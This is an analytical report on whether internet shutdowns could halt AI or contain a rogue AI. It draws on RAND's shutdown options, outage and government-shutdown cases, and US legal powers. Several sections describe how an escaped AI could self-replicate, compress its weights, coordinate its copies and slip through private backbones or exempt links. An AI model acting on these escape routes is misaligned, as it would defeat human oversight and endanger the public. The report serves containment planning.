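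Classified military networks are the most important case. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which cover classified systems (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) adds Oracle as an eighth. These agreements were plans, but classified systems were already running commercial frontier models. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to drop limits on how the military could use Claude. In September an official said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's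 models had therefore stayed in use on some classified systems for about six months after that decision.

Some closed installations also let users change the models. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a product that lets US agencies run Nvidia's open-weight models on isolated systems, train them further on their own data, and keep the resulting weights. Cutting the internet would not stop the agencies from running or training the models on these systems.

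This evidence shows that inference can run without the internet, but it does not show that a large share of the world's inference already does. Microsoft offers large disconnected models only to "qualified customers", and neither Phillips nor Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, says how many organisations have bought such a system. These systems probably account for a small fraction of all AI use, but they belong to militaries and other government bodies, whose use of AI may worry some supporters of a halt more than the public's does.

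Some AI models are small enough to run on ordinary devices. In November 2026, the Indian startup ZenteiQ released two open-source models that need no network connection and can run on a phone with 6 gigabytes of memory, according to Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models*. The larger has 5 billion parameters, which take up about 2.5 gigabytes at half a byte each. In one week that month, three other companies released models that fit on a laptop or a single chip, according to PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House*. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down."

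Models that fit on a phone are far less capable than the best ones in data centres, so someone worried only about the most powerful systems might ignore them. Large open-weight models are harder to ignore because any company or university with a suitable server could keep using them after a cut. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has enough memory to hold a trillion parameters at one byte each. A cut would stop new downloads, but many people would probably download models beforehand if they knew it was coming.

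### Whether AI companies could survive a long cut

Supporters of an internet cut could accept all this and reply that they only need to cut off users, not stop the machines. AI developers earn most of their money from subscriptions and API fees, and most of those customers connect over the public internet. Vajjala's *Why AI Requires a Resilient Internet* argues that the internet will remain essential for access to AI until most AI can run locally or on consumer hardware. A company that uses a chatbot for customer support, for example, would have to go back to human staff during a national outage. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio similarly told ITPro that business processes built around a model could fail overnight if it became unavailable.

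The developer's income would fall just as quickly. Per-token payments would stop at once, and subscribers would soon stop paying for a service they could not reach. Loan repayments, data centre rent, electricity contracts and salaries would continue. Investors would have little reason to fund more chips while customers could not use the existing ones. After enough months, a developer without another source of money would have to sell its chips or switch them off, which would also end its training runs. The loss of income could therefore eventually halt computing that the network cut could not stop technically.

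The number of months that would take is hard to estimate because there are no close precedents. Facebook's outage lasted hours. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, and its other models stayed on sale.

For as long as the developer's money lasted, its next model might get more computing than it would have had without the cut. The developer could move chips that no longer had customers to serve over to research. They would be well suited to reinforcement learning, because much of its computing is used to have a model attempt tasks, which is the same kind of work as answering questions. Some sites that serve customers lack the fast internal links that conventional training needs, but the private backbone could carry the results of those attempts to a site that has them.

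An AI developer's money might also last longer than its ordinary revenue suggests. Firms with private lines could keep buying, and a government that relied on the developer's models for defence could pay to keep it running. Most other businesses would have no such help. Online shops, card payment firms and delivery companies also depend on the internet, and many would run out of cash before a well-funded AI developer did. A government hoping to halt AI by bankrupting its developers would have to keep the internet off while those firms failed.

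## Technical ways to shut down the internet

The internet has no central switch, and no single government could cut every route across it. At most, a government could make the largest networks stop carrying traffic. The internet would then be nearly useless to most people for a while, but some very fast private links would keep working. This might greatly slow the spread of a dangerous AI system, but it would also do serious harm to the public.

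### The question RAND asked

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses the idea in the most detail. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who called a global cut-off almost impossible, complained in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people "throw out these wild options" without considering whether they would work. His paper examines three such options: high-altitude nuclear explosions whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics, a global internet shutdown, and AI programs designed to crowd out or delete the rogue AI.

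He has in mind an extreme emergency in which an AI has escaped human control, has spread or is about to spread to computers around the world, and threatens human life on a large scale or the survival of the US government. RAND has also used a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents as the scenario for a crisis exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025).

In this emergency, the shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and to stop the existing copies from working together. Vermeer does not expect the shutdown to switch off data centres. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting their power, because he is looking for measures with global reach.

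He also considers only what the United States might do alone and at short notice, since a crisis might leave no time for negotiation. Some of his objections would therefore be weaker if many governments had agreed on a plan beforehand, but those about how the internet is built would still apply.

### Withdrawing the routes

The first method would have networks use BGP to withdraw the routes they have announced. *BGP in 2025* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, explains that a router that receives a withdrawal switches to another neighbour's route if it has one. Otherwise, it passes the withdrawal on to its neighbours, which do the same.

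Losing one network seldom disrupts the others much. In 2020, for example, a fault at the American backbone company CenturyLink caused a major outage, but most of the internet kept working. Bringing down the whole internet would require many networks to withdraw their routes at about the same time.

Vermeer considers the largest backbone companies, known as Tier 1 networks. These can reach the entire internet by exchanging traffic with one another for free, while smaller networks have to pay somebody to carry at least part of theirs. If every Tier 1 network withdrew all its routes at once, he thinks nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. For this to work against a rogue AI, he says, three things must be true:

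- The US government could take control of all or nearly all the Tier 1 networks simultaneously.
- The AI could not set up fast routes of its own through smaller networks and private ones.
- The companies could stop routing traffic quickly once the government had control.

The first assumption is doubtful because most Tier 1 networks are probably based outside the United States, and nobody publishes an official list of them. If only the American networks acted, they might cut the United States off from the rest of the world while other countries stayed connected to each other. Monitoring systems would also detect withdrawals on this scale, and some networks would automatically filter or reverse the changes. Vermeer is even more sceptical of the second assumption, because a very capable AI might find routes through systems it already controlled. He concludes that the approach might be feasible,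 at least temporarily, but would be very hard to carry out.

He adds that a complete cut would require withdrawals by all of the internet's "approximately 200,000" networks. That figure is far too high. Huston (2025), in *A Day in the Life of BGP*, counted 83,739 networks on 8 May 2025. APNIC found 77,900 in January 2026, counting only those that use IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems.

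A shutdown also wouldn't need to target most of these networks directly. In Huston's count, 86% carry traffic only for their own users, so they would lose their connection if the networks that serve them stopped working. The remaining networks, about 11,600, carry traffic for others. A government would still struggle to get orders to that many organisations in an afternoon, but the task is much smaller than the RAND figure implies.

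The backbone also looks very concentrated. Huston found that the ten best-connected networks accounted for 82% of the IPv4 links between networks. However, his data come from a single observation point, which receives only the routes that its neighbours pass on and can miss direct links between networks on another continent. Such links are the most likely to survive the loss of the backbone, so the 82% figure probably overstates the internet's fragility.

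The backbone has also become less important. *BGP in 2025* (Huston, 2026) reports that much long-distance traffic has moved to private cloud platforms. Companies keep copies of popular content close to their users, which reduces the need for distant routes. If the Tier 1 networks stopped, people might still be able to watch a film stored at their ISP but not send an email to another continent. Vermeer's claim that nearly everything would become unreachable is therefore probably too strong, although it may hold for smaller organisations that depend on the backbone for most of their connections.

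### Losing the DNS root

The second method would disable the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that matches names to numerical addresses, and leave the routes intact. When someone enters www.example.org, a DNS server run by their ISP or another company looks up the address. If it has no saved answer, it first queries a root server to find out which servers are responsible for names ending in .org. It then queries one of those to find the servers for example.org, which supply the address. Without the root, a DNS server with no saved information couldn't find the servers for .org or any other ending.

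Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer therefore thinks this might be the more practical method for the United States.

The number 13 understates the size of the system. Make Tech Easier explains that it was the largest set of server names that would comfortably fit in one reply under the original rules. Each name now stands for a service that runs at many sites under the same address, and the network sends each query to the site closest in routing terms. In August 2026 the operators had 2,003 of these installations. They also use a variety of software and hardware so that one fault cannot disable them all, according to the *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026). A shutdown would require the operators to act at all their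 sites, or a failure that affected very different systems at once.

Even then, the internet would keep working for a while. DNS servers save the answers they receive, and many network administrators keep a copy of the entire root file. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. But the root file is public, small enough to email, and changes little from day to day, so large ISPs that wanted to keep their customers online could probably do so by loading an old copy. The shutdown might therefore be most effective on its second or third day and then weaken, unless governments also stopped ISPs from restoring service.

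Vermeer's main objection is that an AI may not need domain names. DNS exists because people remember words more easily than numbers, and a program can store the numerical addresses of the machines it needs to reach. This objection is convincing for an AI that has had time to prepare, but less so for today's agents, which use ordinary software that constantly looks up names. In the AWS outage of October 2025, the loss of one database's address broke many other services. Losing the DNS root would probably disrupt an unprepared agent too, but it would be a poor defence against the highly capable AI in Vermeer's scenario.

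### Disconnecting exchange points and cables

The third method is to physically disconnect the internet exchange points and the submarine cables that join continents. These cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents, so cutting them would isolate some regions almost completely.

Vermeer cites one count of more than 1,500 internet exchange points and another of more than 1,000 with at least two networks connected. More than 600 submarine cables were in use or planned in early 2025. To disconnect everything, thousands of people would have to work at hundreds of sites around the world, and almost every government would have to consent. Vermeer considers this impossible to do quickly enough to be useful against a rogue AI, unless the industry first rebuilt the internet to allow rapid disconnection.

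A partial disconnection would take much less. Traffic is concentrated at a small number of exchange points, and Vermeer thinks that disabling the largest 10 to 20, along with some important groups of cables, would probably disrupt most internet traffic. But he also says that losing every exchange point in the world would probably slow traffic rather than halt it. Both claims can be true if the disruption is temporary. Networks would lose their usual routes, then switch to others with less capacity.

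As evidence of this concentration, Vermeer repeats an estimate that 50% to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. The research company TeleGeography had rejected the popular 70% figure years earlier. Stronge (2019), in *Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?*, found that the Washington area, which includes Loudoun County, had about 9% of the United States' international internet capacity, and that only 23% of the world's international capacity connected to the United States. Multiplying the two gives the Washington area about 2% of the world's international capacity.

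That 2% leaves out everything that stays within a country, so it is not a direct measure of traffic. Still, Stronge doubts that even the whole United States carried 70% of the world's traffic at any time in the previous decade, which includes 2016. He later told Cardinal News that the US share of international bandwidth use had fallen from 30% in 2019 to 25% in 2024, and that Miami, New York and Los Angeles each had more international circuits than Washington.

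Northern Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else, with about 13% of the world's capacity, according to a state report cited by Cardinal News. Disconnecting the region would take down many online services, but networks elsewhere could still exchange traffic.

Some countries depend much more on a single building. On 7 July 2025, a fire at the Ramses Central telecom building in Cairo killed four people and badly disrupted internet and telephone service in Egypt. APNIC saw the effect in the routes of four Egyptian networks. Physically cutting the internet might therefore be practical in one country but hopeless worldwide.

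### Links that a public shutdown would miss

Even if governments shut every exchange point and the public backbone, three other types of connection could still carry traffic.

Private backbones matter most for AI, because a rogue AI in one of a cloud company's data centres could use them to reach the others. Large content companies also own submarine cables, so their private networks can cross oceans.

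Many networks also connect directly to each other. Two companies with equipment in the same building can run a cable between their machines and exchange traffic without using the exchange point's shared switches. Turning off the switches would not stop this traffic. Cutting the building's power might stop it once the generators ran out of fuel.

Satellites are slower than fibre, but they can reach places with no working cable. Some pass data to one another by laser, so a message can go up from one country and come down in another. Vermeer points out that satellite operators would have to be shut down separately.

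A complete cut would therefore need the cooperation of many more companies than those usually thought of as running the internet. But each private backbone has a single owner, which can make it easier to shut down than the public internet. In 2021 Facebook took down its entire backbone with one mistaken command. A government that could get orders to a few cloud companies might disconnect their data centres from each other faster than it could disconnect the public, provided the companies' staff still controlled the equipment.

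### How long a model takes to copy

A partial shutdown could still be worthwhile because AI models are large files. The time needed to send one is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so at 100 gigabits a second, a speed that large data centres can easily manage, copying takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 80 seconds.

At 100 megabits a second, typical of a home connection, the same file takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

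The difference matters more if the copies make further copies. If each copy sends the model to one new computer at a time, over its own link at the stated speed, the number of copies doubles with each round of transfers. After ten rounds, one copy has become 1,024.

| Speed of each link | One transfer | From 1 copy to 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 13 minutes |
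| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 9 days |

Real copying would be slower, especially in the top row, because the AI would have to find each suitable server and break into it. That would probably take longer than sending the file over a fast network, but on a slow network the transfer becomes the obstacle. A technician is also far more likely to notice an upload that lasts 22 hours than one that lasts 80 seconds.

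An AI could reduce the delay by compressing its weights. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one would cut the 22 hours to 11, usually with some loss of quality. It could also send a smaller model to do simpler work. If it copied itself widely before anyone ordered a shutdown, slower links would not affect those copies.

A partial cut would do much less to stop the copies from coordinating, because text needs little capacity. At 100 megabits a second, a message several pages long takes less than a thousandth of a second to send. So any realistic shutdown would mainly prevent copying, although Vermeer wants it to prevent coordination too.

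A shutdown would also need to include the private backbones. At its claimed capacity, Microsoft's AI network could carry a terabyte in a fiftieth of a second. If governments cut the public internet first and left such a network running, the AI would lose its connections to ordinary computers but keep its best connections to the machines most able to run it.

### What would still have to happen afterwards

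Vermeer says that a shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate" a rogue AI. Copies already running could continue as long as they had power and working chips. Somebody would have to find each copy and delete it or switch off the machine, without remote access to most of the computers to be checked. Any copy they missed could start spreading again when the network came back. The internet might therefore have to stay off until the search was finished, and nobody could be sure when that was.

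He suggests that AI programs might do the searching, spreading from machine to machine and removing the rogue AI where they found it. He calls the idea speculative and warns that people might lose control of these programs too. The programs would also need a network to spread through. In his example of a combined plan, governments release them first and restrict the internet afterwards, so the rogue AI would still be connected during the period when it could spread most easily.

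A shutdown would also hinder the people responding to the emergency. They would need to compare evidence from different companies, identify affected machines, send software fixes and tell data-centre staff what to turn off, and they do most of this over the internet. Facebook's engineers faced a small version of this problem in 2021, when the outage they were trying to fix also disabled their tools and remote access.

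Governments could keep a separate network for responders, and militaries already have some networks of this kind. But an emergency network that reached every data centre and telecom company would connect the places where the AI was most likely to be, so the AI might use it too. Limiting the network to voice calls would reduce that danger but make it much slower to share logs and software.

Vermeer says an electromagnetic pulse would make sense only if it did more harm to the AI's plans than to people's ability to fight back. The same test should apply to an internet shutdown, which could easily fail it if the AI had prepared for the loss of the network and the responders had not.

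### Hospitals, payments and power

Everyone else would lose the internet at the same time. Vermeer's list of things that depend on it includes financial systems, public safety, traffic control, military functions and the control of industrial equipment. He expects a shutdown without preparation to cause massive economic damage, but does not estimate the cost or the number of deaths. There has never been a global shutdown, so the best evidence comes from accidents.

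In late 2023 the Australian telecom company Optus lost its network for most of a day, leaving about 10 million customers without service. Huston writes that the company appears to have exceeded a default limit on the number of routes its equipment would accept. Some hospitals could not receive phone calls, many shops could not take card payments, and trains in Melbourne stopped for a time. More than 2,000 people tried to call the emergency services and could not get through. Australia's other networks were working normally, so people could borrow a phone or go to a different shop, which they could not do in a general shutdown.

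Hospitals would keep running at first, because ventilators and monitors work without the internet and staff can write on paper. The problems would come from losing what hospitals get from outside, such as patient records stored in a distant data centre, test results, drug deliveries, and calls to doctors who are at home. Staff can manage without these for a few hours, but after a week some patients would probably die for lack of a drug or a diagnosis.

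Payments would fail sooner. The customer's bank usually has to approve each card purchase. Some card machines can accept small purchases offline, but the shop then takes the risk that the customer has no money. Cash would run short, because cash machines also need to contact the bank. Financial markets can also be affected quickly. Cairo's stock exchange suspended trading after the fire there disabled a single telecom building.

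The danger to electricity supplies is harder to judge. Grid companies often control important equipment over their own communication lines, which might keep working. Others lease lines from the telecom firms that a government would order to disconnect. Power stations also need communications to arrange fuel deliveries and repairs and to track demand. If the grid failed during a shutdown, engineers would have to restart it with poor communications, and telecom companies would have trouble restoring communications without power.

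Preparation could reduce much of this harm. Hospitals could keep local copies of their records, banks could approve more payments offline, and grid companies could stop relying on leased lines. A country that had done this could withstand a longer shutdown, but the work would take years, and there would be very little warning in Vermeer's scenario.

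## Telecom licences and government shutdown orders

Governments can make telecom companies switch off the internet, and they often do. In 2011 Egypt disconnected most of its networks in less than half an hour. In 2026 Iran kept roughly 90 million people off the international internet for nearly three months. Telecom companies usually obey such orders, because they cannot operate without a licence and the police can arrest their staff. But governments have designed these orders to cut off people, not computers. Iran's domestic data centres seem to have kept running through most of the shutdown. A cloud company that uses fibre only for its own traffic may not have a telecom licence that a government could revoke.

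### What a licence lets a government do

A telecom company needs a licence to sell phone or internet service. A mobile company also needs the right to transmit on particular radio frequencies (spectrum), and the government can take that right back. In return, the company accepts conditions on routine matters such as coverage and emergency calls, and often a duty to obey national security orders.

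The wording of these powers tends to be broad. India's Unified License, a standard permit introduced in 2013, lets the government suspend an operator's service when it thinks this necessary "in public interest or in the interest of the security of the State". Article 67 of Egypt's 2003 Telecommunication Regulation Law goes further, allowing the authorities to take over any operator's network and call up the employees who run it during a natural disaster, a general mobilisation or "any other cases concerning National Security".

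In practice, a ministry, regulator or security body gives a shutdown order to a telecom company's managers, who pass it to their engineers. The engineers can usually carry it out from a control room by changing the settings of a few important routers.

A company that refuses a shutdown order may face a fine, or lose its spectrum or its whole licence. This is a serious threat because the company cannot move its towers and cables abroad, and they are worth little to it if it can't sell service. Governments usually hesitate to revoke a large operator's licence because millions of customers would lose their phones, but a government that wants those customers offline anyway doesn't have that reason to hesitate. But revocation takes time, and a company prepared to ignore a shutdown order might also ignore a revocation. In the first few hours, managers probably worry more about arrest or soldiers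 arriving at the control room.

These orders have become common. Access Now (2026), a digital rights organisation, counts at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most in any year so far. The previous year's total was 304, and armed conflict was the most common trigger for the third year running, according to Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* (2026). The count includes local cuts and blocks on single messaging apps, so it is better evidence of how readily governments give such orders than of how many could disconnect a whole country.

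### Egypt, January 2011

Protests against Egypt's President Hosni Mubarak began on 25 January 2011. The Los Angeles Times' *Egypt orders mobile phone carriers to suspend service* (2011) reported that the government ordered internet companies to suspend service just after midnight on 28 January. Renesys, a company that monitored internet routing, saw the main providers withdraw their BGP routes one after another over about 20 minutes, as though someone were telephoning each in turn. About nine-tenths of the country's networks disappeared from the global internet.

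The government also told mobile companies to suspend service in selected areas. Vodafone, one of the largest, said at first that Egyptian law gave the authorities the right to issue the order and obliged the company to comply. It restored voice calls on Saturday morning, according to Converge Digest's *Vodafone Restores Cell Phone Service in Egypt* (2011). In a statement that Antara News also carried, Vodafone said it had also complied because the authorities could have closed the network themselves, and restoring service would then have taken much longer.

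*How should Internet and Phone Companies respond in Egypt?* (2011), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, called the claim that Vodafone had no choice a textbook answer, and argued that thinking about companies' duty to respect human rights had moved on from it. By the following Thursday, Vodafone was complaining that the authorities had used emergency powers in the telecoms law to make it and two competitors send text messages the companies had not written, according to Zawya (2011). Vodafone protested to the government after the messages had gone out.

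A small provider called Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online until 31 January. The government restored the internet on 2 February, after about five days. During the shutdown, the submarine cables that cross Egypt kept carrying traffic between Europe and Asia. This may be the most important detail for AI, because a private backbone that only passed through the country would probably have kept working too.

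### Afghanistan, September 2025

The Taliban government cut Afghanistan off from the internet without publicly citing any law. Dawn's *Taliban internet cut sparks Afghanistan telecoms blackout* (2025) reports that earlier in September 2025 the government had begun closing fibre connections in some provinces to prevent "vice", on the orders of its supreme leader. The Internet Society (2025) reports that telecom companies negotiated with the government over these cuts but failed to stop them.

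The government extended the cut to the whole country on Monday 29 September. Kentik (2025), a network-monitoring company, puts the start at 5:08 p.m. local time. Its analyst Doug Madory told DW that the data showed the order had come at 5 p.m., which would mean the operators needed only about eight minutes. However, *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (2025), by IODA, an academic project that detects internet outages, records a drop about an hour and a half earlier, followed by a partial recovery, so the engineers may have needed two attempts. IODA received fewer than 5% of the usual responses to its test messages, and the country's BGP routes fell at the same time. Cloudflare's *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (2025) shows traffic dropping to zero, slightly later in Kabul than elsewhere.

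Mobile phones failed as well, probably because the towers relied on the same fibre. Officials may not have expected this. The Afghan news channel TOLO reported that they had given mobile companies a week to switch off fast data services, which would have been pointless if officials had expected the phones to fail that evening.

The shutdown lasted two days, though some people had heard it might last 30. The United Nations (2025) reports that the fibre network came back at about 5 p.m. on 1 October and that nobody gave an official reason for the cut. One official told the media that the prime minister had ordered the restoration, but the government's own spokesman said several days later that the telecoms ministry had sent him no official communication about it. The government had cut the country off quickly but apparently could not agree on keeping it offline.

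### Iran, January 2026

Iran can shut down its internet more easily than most countries because so much of its international traffic passes through one state-owned company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes TIC as the country's main gateway. A research institute runs a second gateway, mostly for universities.

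On 8 January, as protests spread, the Supreme National Security Council ordered TIC to start a nationwide shutdown, according to Filterwatch (2026), a project that monitors internet controls in Iran. Traffic began to fall steeply at 16:30 UTC and had nearly stopped by 18:45. That is fast enough to hamper a protest but might be too slow for an AI emergency, because in two and a quarter hours a data centre with a 100-gigabit-per-second link could send about 100 copies of a one-terabyte model abroad.

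TIC used a different method from Egypt's. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that more than 80% of Iran's address blocks remained visible in BGP throughout the shutdown. Other networks still had a route to Iran, but TIC's equipment silently discarded most of the traffic that arrived. Because the routes were still in place, TIC could readmit chosen traffic without rebuilding anything. Google Search, for example, started working again on 18 January while most of the foreign internet stayed blocked.

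In this first shutdown, the authorities also cut text messages, landline phones and Iran's National Information Network, a domestic network the state built so that local websites, banks and public services could run without foreign connections. The Internet Society notes that the websites of the main Iranian news agencies became unreachable. Domestic services such as the ride-hailing app Snapp resumed by 17 January, and broader international access returned between 25 and 27 January.

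It is less clear how thoroughly the authorities cut the domestic network. Filterwatch describes a total blackout, but also says that domestic infrastructure stayed up and carried a messaging app for hundreds of thousands of people, so the cut was probably uneven. Shops and apps returned quickly, which suggests that the servers behind them were intact. Many of them may never have stopped running.

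### Iran's data centres in the long shutdown

The second shutdown gives much clearer evidence about data centres. It began on 28 February, shortly after the United States and Israel began striking Iran. Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026) reports that traffic on the three main operators dropped sharply at about 10:30 a.m. and fell almost to zero at about 3:30 p.m. This time the authorities kept the domestic network running from the start, with few interruptions. News agencies published lists of sites that still worked, including search engines, maps, video services, messaging apps and government offices. These sites all need servers, so a good number of Iranian data centres must have been working.

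An accident a month later supports this. A data centre belonging to the internet company HiWeb had kept running without international links, but on 30 March unstable power set fire to several of its server racks. According to Filterwatch's *Under Fire* (2026), everything hosted there went offline, and many people lost their home connections to the domestic network. Other data centres had trouble the same evening.

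However, the domestic services did not run well. Two popular messaging apps had to restrict file sharing within days because so many people had switched to them, and navigation apps lost their live traffic data and often failed to load maps. Most of these problems came from too many users and missing foreign data, which would affect an AI training run less than a navigation app.

Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka used daily scans from outside Iran to count the Iranian machines reachable from the global internet. The count fell from about 935,000 to about 10,000, and on the worst day only about 3,700 were really responding. Three hosting, cloud and content-delivery networks accounted for more than 60% of those. Some were never behind the state's gateway, such as ArvanCloud, which was reachable almost entirely through its sites abroad. But HostIran, a hosting company whose traffic did pass through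 the gateway, kept more than 1,200 addresses reachable for nearly all of a two-week period. So a few servers in Iran had international access even at the low point. The scans could not measure the domestic network, where most of the remaining activity was.

A training run in one of these data centres would therefore probably have continued, because the centre would still have had electricity, its internal links and any staff who could reach the building or log in from within Iran. In March 2025, Iran International quoted Hamidreza Rabiei, one of the researchers behind a national AI platform, as saying that nothing would happen to the platform if the internet went down, because it used no foreign services. He said this before the shutdowns, and the developers do not appear to have published anything about how the platform performed during them. Iran also has few advanced AI chips, so the evidence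 concerns ordinary data centres more than those that train frontier models.

A government that wanted to stop AI could instead order the data centres to shut down too, but it would then lose the services that make a long shutdown bearable. In January, Iran cut off much of its domestic network and began to restore it after nine days, partly because of the economic damage. From the end of February until 26 May, it kept international connections cut but left the domestic network running. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count this as 86 days and Filterwatch (2026) as 88, because they date the start differently. The comparison is rough, because one shutdown was a response to a protest movement and the other to a war. Even so, a halt that also closed data centres would probably be harder to sustain than what Iran did.

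Internet access was only partly restored. Cloudflare (2026) found that traffic on 26 May reached 40% of the year's earlier peak. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that another measure, how many devices could connect at all, had recovered to 86%. Many Iranians were online again but could do much less than before.

Filterwatch's *From Partial Internet Restoration to Tighter Control Over Data Centers* (2026) says that as data centres got their foreign connections back, the authorities were making stable access conditional on identity checks of the people who rent servers. They reportedly planned to record each customer, the services bought and the addresses used, apparently to find the servers that people use to get around censorship. A government could use the same rule to find out who was renting AI chips, and could threaten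 to disconnect any data centre that didn't report it. This would be less drastic than a shutdown and probably more useful for controlling AI.

### Companies that resisted

Iran's government could close the international gateway through its own company, but it needed Irancell, the second-largest mobile operator, to switch off its own domestic phone network. Irancell's chief executive, Alireza Rafiei, took about two hours to block calls on the evening of 8 January, and the company's state-backed majority shareholders replaced him with a military veteran, according to Bloomberg's *MTN's Iran troubles deepen with CEO ousted over shutdown delay* (2026). MTN, the South African company that owns the other 49%, had no warning. The Iranian news agency Fars, whose report CTV News carried, accused Irancell of disobeying orders, but industry insiders told Filterwatch that Rafiei had only disagreed about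 the technical method.

Telenor, a Norwegian company, tried a more open form of resistance in Myanmar. After the army seized power in February 2021, it ordered mobile operators to block websites and then to cut mobile data. Myanmar's telecommunications law lets the ministry direct a licence holder to suspend service in an emergency. Telenor objected publicly and listed the orders on its website, until it said in mid-February that it could no longer do so. But it carried out the orders, partly, it said, to keep its employees safe. It decided to leave the country that summer, and later explained that the authorities were pressing it to activate surveillance equipment. The sale went through in March 2022, and a local company ended up with most of the business. Through Telenor's objections, the public learned what was happening and the network eventually changed owners, but the objections did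 not prevent the shutdowns.

Courts have had more success against shutdown orders, though not quickly. In January 2019 Zimbabwe's largest mobile operator, Econet, shut down its internet service and said its managers would have gone to prison if it had refused. About a week later the High Court ruled that the minister behind the order had no power to give it, and Econet restored full service. An operator can therefore obey an order and still see it overturned later. That delay might be enough for an emergency halt to AI, since the first few days would matter most, but a halt that had to last for months would need a legal basis that survived a challenge.

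### Networks that a licence may not reach

All this supports the third premise fairly well for public networks, but less well for the networks between AI data centres. A licence usually covers the sale of communications to the public, so a cloud company that moves only its own data over its own fibre may need no licence, or only a simple registration. Much depends on the laws of the United States, Europe and China, where most of the chips are. Some cloud companies lease their fibre from a licensed operator, and a government could order that operator to disconnect them. If the company owns the cable and the equipment at both ends, the government would need some other legal power.

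Governments also exempt some users from shutdowns. In Iran, officials and friendly journalists kept unrestricted phones, and some traders and professors could go online at supervised sites. A government that halted AI would face strong pressure to exempt its military and security services, which are the users most likely to have air-gapped models already. A rogue AI could also escape through an exempt connection if it could reach one.

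Satellite terminals are another gap. During Iran's January shutdown, people shared Starlink terminals that connected thousands of others. The police went after users and sellers, and on 30 March the national police chief announced 46 arrests in 19 provinces and the seizure of 139 terminals and routers. The crackdown probably discouraged many people, but it did not close the gap, and even one terminal can carry a great deal of text.

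Iran could not threaten Starlink's licence because Starlink had none there. To serve customers in a country, a satellite company normally needs that country's permission, known as landing rights, and the right to use radio spectrum there. The government that authorises the satellites has more control, because it can forbid them to transmit anywhere. This could matter more if companies put AI chips in orbit. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million satellites that would serve as data centres. The company holding the licence would also own the chips, which is seldom true of telecom companies on the ground. An order to stop transmitting would not switch the chips off, since they would run on solar power, and lasers could carry some of the data without using licensed radio spectrum. But the satellites would still need radio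 links for control, and the US government could threaten to revoke the whole constellation's licence unless SpaceX shut down the chips.

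## Legal powers in the countries with the most AI compute

The United States has the most AI computing power of any country, but its government has unusually little power to shut down the internet through licences, because American companies need no federal licence to sell broadband over fixed lines. The President has an emergency power over communications, but it dates from the telegraph era and may not cover the internet. China's government has much firmer control over its networks and data centres.

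Instead of cutting the network, a government could give orders directly to the companies that run AI. The US government did this in June 2026, when one order to Anthropic took two of the world's most capable models offline everywhere. US law has no clear rules for such orders, and bills that would create them have not passed.

### The President's emergency power

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) lets the President close communications facilities in an emergency, with different rules for radio and wires.

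The US President can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, or "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency". This power would probably cover mobile-phone towers and satellite ground stations, because they use radio. A dangerous AI system outside human control would easily count as a national emergency.

AI data centres, however, depend on fibre-optic cable. This probably counts as wire, because the Act's definition includes cables and "other like connection". Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and set a stricter condition for using it. The President must first proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". The President can then close any facility for wire communication or put a government department in charge of it. The power lapses six months after the war or threat ends,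 or sooner if Congress votes to end it.

A President could plausibly proclaim a threat of war if a foreign government had released the AI, but the proclamation would be harder to justify if the AI had escaped from a company in San Francisco.

Lawyers also disagree about whether section 706 covers the internet at all. Those who think it does point to the Act's broad definition of wire communication, which includes signals "of all kinds" and the equipment that carries them. In 2010, when critics called their cybersecurity bill an internet kill switch, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins replied that the President could already shut down networks under the 1934 Act, and that their bill, which never passed, would narrow that power. Senator Rand Paul's 2020 bill to remove the power, the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act, also failed, but its introduction suggests that he thought the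 power might exist.

The counterargument is that Congress was thinking of telephones and telegraphs in 1942. The Supreme Court has recently expected clear wording from Congress before accepting that an old law gives the government a power of vast economic importance, and the power to shut down the internet would be one. An order to shut down the whole internet would also face a First Amendment challenge because it would restrict the speech of hundreds of millions of people.

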